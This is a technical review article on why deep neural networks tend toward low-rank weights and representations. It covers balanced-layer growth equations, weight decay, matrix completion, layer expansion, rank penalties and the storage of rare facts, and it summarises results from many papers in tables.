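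| Layers L | Smaller value | Ratio (4 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 36 |
| Limit of many layers | 0.013 | 76 |

With one layer, both values grow by the same amount, so the gap between them becomes small relative to their size. With two layers, they grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays the same. With three or more layers, the larger value grows by a larger percentage, so the ratio increases.

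In practice, the gradient along a singular direction shrinks as the network fits the data in that direction, and the smaller singular value can then catch up if fitting the data requires it. Unequal growth therefore keeps the product low-rank only if several matrices fit the data or if training stops early.

Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, explain when the assumption of balance is reasonable. Under gradient flow, the difference VᵀV − WWᵀ between neighbouring layers stays constant throughout training. Small starting weights make this difference small, so the network trains almost as if it were balanced. Independent Gaussian layers of variance 1/n are not balanced, and gradient flow never corrects this, so in the idealised case a trace of the starting weights always survives. (Cohen and colleagues interpret training's preference for low rank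 as an effect of volume, a view related to the entropy that Portilheiro and colleagues derived from symmetries.)

### Learning one direction at a time

Inputs and desired outputs are usually more strongly correlated along some directions than others. In a two-layer linear network with very small initial weights, the weights along each direction at first grow exponentially, at a rate set by this correlation. Suppose the weights start at 0.0001 and two directions have growth rates of 2 and 1. When the weights in the first direction reach 1, those in the second have reached only 0.01. A direction's contribution to the end-to-end matrix is a product of two weights, so the second direction contributes about a ten-thousandth as much as the first.

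*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that such a network first learns an approximately rank-one map. The error then stays almost level while the next direction grows, and drops again when the network reaches rank two. This pattern repeats as the rank increases. If all the correlations are equally strong, a two-layer network learns every direction at once.

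Larger isotropic random starting weights shorten these plateaus, and large enough ones generally eliminate them. But Zhang and colleagues found that large starting weights of nearly low rank also lead to learning in stages, so the rank of the starting weights can matter as well as their size. If each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are combined into one vector, and all these vectors lie in an r-dimensional subspace, gradient flow keeps them there and the network's rank can't exceed r. A network that starts close to such a subspace can stay near it for some time.

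A deep Gaussian network does not start close to one. Its end-to-end matrix may be almost rank one, but each layer has full rank, and its units have independent weights. The result therefore doesn't show that the bias of Gaussian products persists in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also analyse the training dynamics only for two-layer networks, although their simulations of several deeper networks show similar stages.

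Training can also create low-rank structure that the starting weights don't have. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) studies infinitely wide linear networks with a fixed set of inputs. Before training, every layer has the same Gram matrix as the inputs, so depth has not reduced its rank. A single gradient step then adds a rank-one term that depends on the inputs and their target values. In layer l, the size of this term is proportional to l(l+1)(2l+1)/6, which is 1 in the first layer and 385 in the tenth.

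### How a small gap becomes a large one

*Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* (Shin and Yun, 2026) analyses a problem that shows how the starting gap and the training dynamics combine. A linear network must complete a 2×2 matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 and whose other entries are unknown. Filling in ones gives a matrix of rank one, and filling in zeros gives the identity matrix, which has rank two. Both fit the data perfectly.

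Suppose every layer starts as the same matrix, with one positive number on the diagonal and a smaller positive number off it. The layers are then balanced, and the data pull equally on both singular values at all times. Training ends when s1 + s2 = 2. With four layers, 1/√s2 − 1/√s1 stays constant, as in the earlier example, and this determines the final matrix:

| s1 and s2 at the start | Ratio at the start | Ratio after training |
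|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.04 and 0.01 | 4 | 64 |
| 0.0000011 and 0.000001 | 1.1 | 4,500 |

With initial weights of ordinary size, training only slightly increases the initial ratio between the singular values. With tiny initial weights, a 10% difference between the singular values at the start leads to an effectively rank-one matrix. If the singular values start out exactly equal, they stay equal, and even a very deep network completes the matrix as the identity.

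Shin and Yun prove this pattern for matrices of any size with blocks of known, equal entries along the diagonal. With three or more layers and unequal starting singular values, the result approaches rank one as the starting weights shrink. With two layers, the final ratio does not depend on their size. In simulations of the 2×2 problem with small Gaussian starting weights, networks with three to five layers also tended towards rank one, but two-layer networks did not.

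The difference comes from shared weights. In a two-layer network, the top-left entry of the product uses one row of the second matrix and one column of the first, and the bottom-right entry uses the other row and column, so the two entries train separately. A third matrix in the middle contributes to both entries, so fitting one also affects the other.

Two-layer networks can also keep a high rank that they learned earlier. Shin and Yun trained one from a multiple of the identity to match the two diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix, both equal to 1. The network learned the identity matrix, which has rank two. They then revealed a third entry and continued training. If that entry is 0.5, the last entry must be 2 for the matrix to have rank one, but they prove that the network makes it negative. The network already fits the diagonal, so it needs only a small change to fit the third entry and stays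 close to its earlier solution.

The same contrast appeared when networks completed a 100×100 matrix of rank five. They trained first on 2,000 entries, then on those plus 1,000 more. Two-layer networks had difficulty reducing the rank of their solutions in the second stage, while deeper networks had already found lower-rank solutions in the first.

### Weight decay

Many training recipes include weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all the squared weights. In a deep linear network, this also penalises rank. To produce a singular value s, the layers need L factors whose product is s, and the sum of their squares is smallest when the factors are equal. The lowest possible sum of squared weights for a given end-to-end matrix is therefore

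L · (s1^(2/L) + s2^(2/L) + … + sn^(2/L)).

The 100×100 identity matrix and a rank-one matrix with s1 = 10 have the same sum of squared entries. For the identity, the sum in brackets is 100 at every depth. For the rank-one matrix, it is 100 with one layer, 10 with two and about 1.6 with ten. As depth increases, the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the exact rank.

In networks with three or more layers, weight decay can also make an initial low-rank bias permanent. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the growth equation for balanced layers becomes

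ds/dt = L · s^(2−2/L) · g − 2λL · s.

When s is small enough, the second term is larger than the first, so the singular value shrinks to zero even though increasing it would fit the data better. With λ = 0.001 and g = 1, this happens when s is below about 0.000004 in a four-layer network and below about 0.0004 in a ten-layer one. In a two-layer network, both terms are proportional to s, so the starting value doesn't affect which is larger. The weakest directions of a deep Gaussian product could easily start below such a threshold. *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2024) proves that a small enough penalty avoids solutions whose rank is too low to fit the data, as long as training without the penalty would have fitted the data.

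Wang and Jacot also show that stochastic gradient descent can remove the influence of the starting weights. They study matrix completion, where each training step uses one randomly chosen known entry. By chance, many steps in a row may use entries from the same few columns. Weight decay then shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero, and the rank falls. If the steps are small enough, the rank cannot rise again, because weight decay affects very small singular values more strongly than the data does. The network therefore eventually reaches approximate rank one from any starting point, even if the true matrix has a higher rank.

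The theorem does not guarantee that this happens within a practical training time. Wang and Jacot warn that the average wait can be "absurdly large". The proof also requires extremely small steps and entries drawn independently, whereas most training passes through a shuffled dataset. In their experiments with larger steps, all five networks with four layers dropped to a lower rank within 5,000 steps, but none of the five with three layers did.

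### From separation to alignment

Ordinary Gaussian layers are neither balanced nor very small, so the growth equation doesn't strictly apply to them. Haas and colleagues propose that the initial separation of singular values can replace balance. Their argument has three steps, and the first is that the exponents of gated products imply this separation.

The second step is an alignment theorem for a product AB, where the matrix B acts first and the matrix A acts on the result. If A has widely separated singular values, the directions in which AB produces its largest outputs are almost the same as those of A alone, for nearly any B. For example, suppose A keeps the horizontal direction unchanged and shrinks the vertical direction to 1%, while B adds each vector's horizontal component to its vertical one. For inputs of equal length, B alone produces its largest output at about 58 degrees to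 the horizontal, while AB produces its largest output within 0.6 degrees of the horizontal. In a deep product, the last layers therefore largely determine the main output directions, and by the same reasoning the first layers largely determine the main input directions.

In the third step, Haas and colleagues assume that these main directions agree throughout the network, and that the logarithm of each singular value changes at a steady rate from layer to layer. Each singular value then approximately follows the growth equation for balanced layers, multiplied by a factor that can differ between singular values. If this is right, the low-rank bias of random weights leads directly into training dynamics that strengthen it.

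Haas and colleagues state that they have not joined the steps into a full proof. The theorem on separation applies to untrained weights, and the theorem on alignment holds in the limit of increasing separation. The third step assumes that both patterns continue during training and that the gates stay fixed. In a real ReLU network, the gates change as the weights do.

Experiments by Haas and colleagues support parts of the argument. They compared the output directions of a random product of width 128 with those of its last half, using a correlation that is 1 when each direction matches its counterpart. The correlation was 0.26 for two layers, 0.49 for ten and 0.84 for twenty. The correlation is also high when directions mix only with their neighbours in the ordering by singular value, so these values don't imply that each direction matched exactly. Such mixing is likely even at twenty layers,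 where the top singular values are still close together. In a ten-layer gated network trained on handwritten digits, alignment was stronger after training than before, and the logarithms of the singular values still changed steadily from layer to layer.

### Changing the optimiser and the starting weights

Huh and colleagues trained linear networks with several methods, and depth lowered the final spectral entropy under all of them. The methods included random search; three gradient-based methods (SGD, Nesterov momentum and Adam); L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the error; and CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that uses no gradients.

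The effect of depth is therefore not specific to one optimiser. But this test cannot separate the initial bias from the effect of training itself, because the deeper networks also started with lower-rank representations. The results for nonlinear networks of up to 16 layers have the same limitation. Training moved the spectral entropy of these networks towards that of the task, but the deeper ones still ended with lower entropy, even though all of them fitted the training data.

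Huh and colleagues tested whether depth still affects rank after training when networks of every depth start from the same distribution. They trained linear networks with 32×32 matrices on a target of rank 24 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), using the best learning rate for each depth. They first gave each network the usual random weights. They then repeated the test with every network starting from the distribution of a 32-layer product, so the shallow ones began with the same low rank as the deepest. The shallow networks still ended with higher-rank representations than the deep ones. Huh and colleagues conclude that the number of layers matters more than the starting weights, though they call the latter "not insignificant".

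However, the deepest networks in this test did not fit their training data. A network that has learned only some of the 24 directions has a low rank because it has not finished learning. Huh and colleagues reply that they searched extensively for better training settings, but failing to find any doesn't show that deep networks tend to learn the low-rank solutions among those that fit the data.

The growth equation may explain why the deep networks failed. With Gaussian layers of variance 1/n, the Lyapunov exponents put the 24th singular value of a 32-layer product at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the pull from the data is constant at g = 1, this value would take about 11 units of time to reach 1 in a balanced two-layer network, but about 35 million in a balanced 32-layer one. Gaussian layers are not balanced, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they are consistent with shallow networks recovering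 from a low-rank start that deep networks cannot escape in the available time. On this reading, depth determines how quickly a network can leave its starting point, and the low starting rank contributes to the result in deep networks.

Shin and Yun's results are also evidence that starting weights matter. In their matrix-completion problem, a deep network that starts from a multiple of the identity keeps its high rank at every depth.

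Huh and colleagues also tried low-rank starting weights in an image classifier. Accuracy changed from 86.9% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 57.0% to 57.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These differences are within the variation between runs. When they instead replaced each linear layer with a product of two, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. Low-rank starting weights alone therefore didn't reproduce the effect of the extra layers. Because the comparison is of accuracy, it doesn't establish how much of the low starting rank remained after training.

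Huh and colleagues measured the effective rank of the weights in a similar classifier throughout training on CIFAR-100. The rank first fell and then rose, a pattern that theories based on balanced layers and very small initial weights do not explain.

### Memory of the starting scale

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much a trained image classifier still depends on the scale of its starting weights. They trained ResNets, convolutional networks with skip connections and batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10. For each training method, they tried 25 starting scales from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten random seeds each. They measured the dependence as the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across the scales.

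The following results are for a nine-layer network with batches of 128 images:

| Training method | Difference in accuracy across scales |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 points |
| Adam, low learning rate | 4.3 points |
| SGD, tuned recipe | 0.0 points |

With plain SGD at a low learning rate, networks with the smallest starting weights reached about 85% accuracy and those with the largest reached 59%, although all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs made almost no difference. The tuned recipe, which combines a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the training images, gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

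Das and colleagues explain these differences by how fast each method destroys quantities that gradient flow would preserve. In a network that multiplies two weights a and b, for example, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so the final weights depend on the starting ones. Weight decay shrinks this quantity exponentially, so the remaining influence of the starting weights depends on the strength of the weight decay multiplied by the sum of all the learning rates used. A gap of 17.4 points remained when this product was about 0.9, but the gap was below one point when the product was about 4.7. Noise from small batches also reduces the influence of the starting weights, but at a rate proportional to the square of the learning rate, which makes it very slow when the learning rate is low.

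These experiments varied the scale of the starting weights, which does not affect their rank. In a standard ResNet, batch normalisation follows each convolution and cancels the scale of its weights. The starting scale therefore has almost no effect on how an untrained network classifies images, so the prior over classifications is nearly the same at every scale.

The starting scale of the weights also affects training. If the weights before a normalisation step are 25 times larger, their gradients are 25 times smaller, so the relative change in the weights per SGD step is 625 times smaller. Adam largely corrects for the size of the gradients, so with Adam the relative change is only about 25 times smaller. Much of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from how far the weights move during training, rather than from an initial bias towards some functions that survives training.

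Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from training rather than from the random starting weights. Their results show that the tuned recipe removes the effect of scale, but they do not test whether it also removes a preference for low rank. Such a preference would not affect their measure if it were equally strong at every starting scale.

### Depth and width in trained classifiers

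Recent work has also found that depth lowers the final rank of classifiers trained without weight decay. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) study a deep linear network that assigns examples to K classes, in which the representations entering the first layer are also freely trainable. In shallow versions, training spreads the class averages as far apart in angle as possible, a pattern known as neural collapse, which has rank K − 1. Garrod and colleagues prove that with enough layers and classes, some lower-rank arrangements reach a lower error with the same total weight size.

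Low rank has this advantage because it preserves size better through repeated multiplication. Suppose five matrices each have squared entries that sum to one and r equal singular values, in matching directions. The size of their product is 1/81 for r = 9, the rank of neural collapse with ten classes, and 1/4 for r = 2. The classification loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so training can favour the rank-two arrangement even though the angles between its classes are smaller.

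Garrod and colleagues also find that when the network multiplies three or more matrices, larger singular values grow proportionally faster at first, as in the growth equation. This favours low rank if the singular values start out unequal. But in wide random networks, the few directions that distinguish the classes start with nearly equal singular values. Garrod and colleagues prove that as the width increases and the starting weights shrink, the first changes to the outputs approach the pattern of neural collapse, with K − 1 equally strong directions. In simulations, wider linear networks also ended with a higher effective rank.

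The results were similar for ordinary image classifiers. Garrod and colleagues added extra ReLU layers to the end of a 20-layer ResNet and trained it on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Adding more layers lowered the effective rank of the average outputs for the classes, and making them wider generally raised it. The effect of depth was stronger on the digits. Shin and Yun compared trained ResNets of 18 to 101 layers and trained VGG networks (convolutional networks without skip connections) of 11 to 19 layers, and also found a lower average effective rank in the deeper networks. They used three optimisers but didn't separate the effect of training from that of the starting weights.

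The results on width are better evidence that the starting weights matter. The growth equation for balanced layers doesn't contain the width, so wide and narrow linear networks differ mainly in how equal their singular values are at the start, and this difference still affects their final rank. However, wide networks start with almost no low-rank bias, and this partly counteracts the tendency of depth to lower the rank during training.

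## When does a preference for low rank help, and when does it hurt?

A preference for low rank helps when the target depends on few directions of the input and the training data are too scarce or noisy to determine it, but hurts when the target depends on many directions, including weak ones. Replacing single layers with chains of linear layers improved several image classifiers. Low-rank starting weights alone did not improve them, so the low rank of random products is probably not the main cause.

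### What low rank saves

Suppose we observe every entry of an n×n matrix with independent noise of variance σ². Copying the observations gives an average total squared error of n²σ². If we know that the matrix has rank r, we only need to estimate r(2n − r) numbers, and when the noise is small the best fit of that rank has an error of about r(2n − r)σ². For n = 32:

| Rank of the target | Error, relative to copying the observations |
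|---|---|
| 4 | 23% |
| 16 | 75% |
| 30 | 99.6% |

Knowing the rank removes about three quarters of the error at rank 4 and almost none at rank 30. Assuming too low a rank adds s² to the error for each missing direction with singular value s.

Huh and colleagues trained linear networks of different depths on targets of rank 4, 16 and 30. Deeper networks had lower test error at rank 4 and higher test error at rank 30. At ranks 4 and 16, networks of every depth fitted the training data perfectly, so a failure to fit can't explain their differences in test error. In a separate test with ReLU networks that all reached zero training error, those with four or eight layers did better on new data than shallower or deeper ones.

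*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) derives upper limits on the gap between training and test error that are tighter when the weights have low rank. In one experiment, widening a network changed neither its accuracy nor this gap, and the new limits grew more slowly with width than earlier ones. These limits apply regardless of why the rank is low, but they don't guarantee that a low-rank network can fit the data.

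### Deep networks and high-rank targets

A preference for low rank hurts most clearly in a regression experiment by Huh and colleagues. They trained ReLU networks with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and 64 units per layer to reproduce linear maps of rank 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64. Shallow networks reached zero training loss. In networks of up to about 60 layers, the loss grew with both depth and the rank of the target map.

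Each network had 128 training examples, enough to determine a linear map with 64 inputs. The experiment therefore measures whether a network can fit a high-rank map, rather than which map it learns when several fit the data. Up to rank 32, networks of every depth can represent the target exactly, because 64 units can carry the positive and negative parts of 32 numbers from layer to layer. At rank 64, an exact representation requires bias terms that keep the units active.

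Since a solution exists, the failure could be due to poor optimisation. Huh and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each network, several starting scales and five random seeds. They trained for 24,000 epochs, although about 1,000 were enough for shallow networks. They acknowledge that a better optimiser might succeed, and that high-rank targets needed much finer tuning.

A related search, on a deep linear network with a target of rank 24, is also inconclusive. Training diverged at a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.05, the loss fell to 0.08 within 3,000 epochs and stayed there until epoch 10,000. This looks like a floor, but the best schedule from the search lowers the learning rate whenever progress stalls, which can also keep the loss level. At 0.001, the loss was still falling when training ended.

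Poor optimisation and low-rank bias are also hard to separate here, because gradients vanish along the weak directions of a deep product.

The same difficulty in fitting can help when the training data are noisy. Huh and colleagues added fixed random errors to the outputs of a rank-24 target, which made the relationship between inputs and outputs look full-rank. Shallow linear networks fitted the errors perfectly. Deeper ones couldn't, and they predicted the noiseless outputs better. The best depth varied with the amount of noise.

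### Replacing one layer with several

Huh and colleagues replaced each linear layer with a chain of linear layers to use the effect of depth without enlarging the set of functions a network can compute. During training, a weight matrix W becomes a product such as W4W3W2W1, with no activation between the factors. After training, multiplying the factors gives a single matrix, so the finished network has its original size. For a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across an image, the additional factors are 1×1 convolutions, which mix channels at each position. Huh and colleagues note that Guo, Alvarez and Salzmann made a similar observation in 2020 in work on compressing networks.

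In their small image classifier, one fully connected layer has 512 inputs and 256 outputs, which gives 131,072 weights. Fourfold expansion raises this to 917,504 during training, but the collapsed layer has 131,072 again.

They tested the method on a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives accuracy when they expanded both kinds of layer:

| Expansion | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
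|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| Twofold | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| Fourfold | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| Eightfold | 88.0% | 61.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the convolutional layers. Expanding only the fully connected layers eightfold lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.0 point. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best test accuracy reached at any time during training.

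On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, twofold expansion helped less as the original networks got deeper. The gain was 1.8 points for the 8-layer AlexNet, 0.9 for ResNet-10 and 0.4 for ResNet-18. Expansion did not help ResNet-34, though Huh and colleagues say in one place that the expanded version did worse and in another that they saw no noticeable improvement.

They conclude that too many layers can penalise a model excessively. The pattern fits this explanation, but AlexNet differs from the ResNets in lacking skip connections as well as in depth. These results date from 2021 to 2023 and concern networks far weaker than current image classifiers.

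### Starting from low-rank weights

Expansion changes both the starting distribution and the training dynamics. The participation ratio is about 256 for a 512×512 Gaussian layer and about 102 for a product of four such layers. If this lower starting rank caused the improvement, giving the ordinary network low-rank starting weights should help too. But the low-rank start that Huh and colleagues tried changed accuracy by −0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and +0.2 points on CIFAR-100, which is within the variation between runs.

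This is strong evidence against the simplest claim, that a low-rank start alone improves generalisation. But the start could still matter in combination with depth. Weak directions recover quickly in a single layer but slowly in a chain of four factors, so a low-rank start could last longer in the chain.

A converse test would separate the two possibilities. It would start one factor of an expanded square layer as a Gaussian matrix and the others as random orthogonal matrices. Their product has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary Gaussian layer, so any remaining gain in accuracy could not come from a lower starting rank. Huh and colleagues did not include this test in their comparison of classifiers, and their control covers only one small architecture and two related datasets.

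More recent work gives low-rank starts little support. In *Q3R*, Ghosh, Nguyen and Kümmerle (2025) trained a small vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens, on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on rank. It reached 70.0% accuracy from a low-rank start and 72.2% from an ordinary one. Both versions had the penalty, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a low-rank start without it.

The directions contained in the starting weights also matter. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) compares full networks with networks whose weights have a restricted rank. On images of clothing, the restricted network nearly matched the full one when it started in a suitable subspace, but got stuck at a clearly worse solution when it started in a random one. When the final layers of a VGG-16 classifier were restricted in the same way, a random subspace left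 accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the level of guessing. The dominant directions of a Gaussian product are also random. Training can still change them because the product keeps full exact rank, but its low effective rank contains no information about which directions the task needs.

The size of the starting weights can matter more than their rank. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025), ReLU networks all began with an effective rank of 5, which soon fell if the starting weights were small but stayed near 5 for a long time if they were large.

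### Penalising rank directly

If low rank is what makes expansion work, a penalty on rank should have a similar benefit. Huh and colleagues compared several penalties on the same small classifier:

| Change to training | Gain on CIFAR-10 | Gain on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on effective rank (spectral entropy) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Penalty on the sum of singular values | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Penalty on stable rank | +0.9 | +1.3 |
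| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Twofold expansion | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Twofold expansion and penalty on absolute size | +2.8 | +6.3 |

Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The penalty on spectral entropy, the measure Huh and colleagues use throughout their work, had no clear effect. The most successful penalty on CIFAR-100 pushes individual weights towards zero and doesn't target rank. This weakens the case that low rank explains the gains from expansion.

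Huh and colleagues suggest that expansion combines a bias in the parameterisation with a bias of gradient descent, which a penalty might not reproduce. They also point out that a penalty keeps changing the weights after the network has fitted its training data. Both points are plausible, but they don't rule out explanations, such as easier optimisation, in which low rank is only a side effect.

Ghosh and colleagues had mixed results with a newer penalty on a smoothed sum of the logarithms of the singular values. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it changed the accuracy of vision transformers by at most about three points in either direction. On ImageNet, it raised a larger transformer's accuracy from 51.8% to 58.2%. Some of that gain may have little to do with rank, because the comparison was with the Adam optimiser without a penalty, and for some matrices the method acts much like ordinary weight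 decay.

### Tests on transformers

Expansion has since been used to compress networks. *Structure-Preserving Network Compression Via Low-Rank Induced Training Through Linear Layers Composition* (2024) introduced LoRITa, which trains chains of linear layers with weight decay, collapses each chain into one layer, and discards the smallest singular values. Ghosh and colleagues tested LoRITa on two vision transformers. The table gives accuracy at full size and after the truncated layers are reduced to 20% of their parameters. It uses the expanded version with the highest full-size accuracy.

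| Model, data and expanded layers | Ordinary: full size | Ordinary: truncated | Expanded: full size | Expanded: truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10, attention and feed-forward | 68.4% | 12.1% | 74.5% | 45.6% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10, attention only | 70.3% | 54.3% | 76.0% | 25.9% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100, attention only | 46.9% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 24.0% |

Expansion raised the small model's accuracy by about six points and lowered the large model's by about the same amount. The original depth can't explain this reversal, because both models have 12 layers in their standard form. The larger model also had a harder dataset. Ghosh and colleagues chose the learning rates to suit the ordinary networks, which may have disadvantaged the expanded ones.

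The truncation results also complicate the low-rank explanation, because they show that expansion can improve accuracy without making a network easier to truncate. A network whose weights are closer to low rank should generally lose less accuracy when its small singular values are removed. But when only the attention layers were expanded, the small model lost 50 points, compared with 16 for the unexpanded version, even though the expanded model was more accurate before truncation.

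Comparisons of deep and wide language models are a less direct test. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) finds that a 36-layer model is consistently better than a wider 9-layer model with the same number of parameters outside the embeddings (1.01 billion). *The Depth Delusion* (2026) keeps the width at 512 and varies the depth. The loss fell from 3.945 with 2 layers to 3.435 with 16, then rose to 3.468 with 24, although the 24-layer model had a quarter more parameters. At a fixed depth of 16, every increase in width up to 1,536 lowered the loss.

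These results are compatible, because a 36-layer model with the usual proportions of a transformer would be about 1,500 units wide. Its L/n would be about 0.024, which is below the 0.031 of the best model at width 512 and about half the 0.047 of the 24-layer model. But neither comparison isolates a preference for low rank. Extra nonlinear layers let a network compute more functions, and skip connections and normalisation already prevent most of the initial loss of directions. The small rise in loss at 24 layers could also come from training settings that suit shallower models better.

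### Weak directions that matter

In classification, a preference for low rank can make the rank too low. In neural collapse, the symmetric arrangement typical of shallow networks, the averages of ten classes span nine directions, and any two are about 96 degrees apart. Garrod and colleagues prove that in the limit of many layers, under some symmetry assumptions, training favours an arrangement that uses only two directions and spaces the classes evenly around a circle. With ten classes, neighbours are 36 degrees apart. The network's predictions can be more confident, but it distinguishes the classes less well.

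In 45 classifiers trained on handwritten digits, lower effective rank generally went with worse accuracy on new images, though some networks with high rank also generalised poorly. The best solutions had about nine directions, which is low compared with the network's width but as many as the symmetric arrangement requires.

Low-rank bias favours strong directions, which may not be the relevant ones. *OFBD* (2026) makes this argument about image datasets in which some classes have very few examples. Backgrounds such as grass or sky recur across many classes, so they produce a few strong directions that a network learns early. A rare class has too few examples for the network to learn the varied features of the object itself, so the network may rely on the background instead.

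Storing facts is an even clearer example of a task that needs many directions. A matrix can store facts by mapping a vector for each question to a vector for its answer. If the question vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, and the answer vectors are too, storing 1,000 facts equally well takes 1,000 equal singular values. If 20% of the facts make up 80% of the training data, with each common fact appearing 16 times as often as each rare one, then one step of gradient descent from zero gives the common facts singular values about 16 times as large. The participation ratio is then only about 206, and the matrix has barely begun to store the other 800 facts.

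In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare training methods on this model. Muon is an optimiser that makes all singular values of each weight update roughly equal, and they prove that it learns common and rare facts almost equally well in this setting. They also trained a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 fictional people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon and Adam both did well on the people who appeared often, but Muon did much better on those who appeared rarely. In separate training on web text, Muon produced weight matrices with a higher effective rank.

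Changing the optimiser altered both the rank of the weights and how quickly the model learned rare facts, so these experiments do not prove that low rank caused the errors. The bias they measured also arises during training on uneven data, and could occur even if the starting weights were not biased towards low rank.
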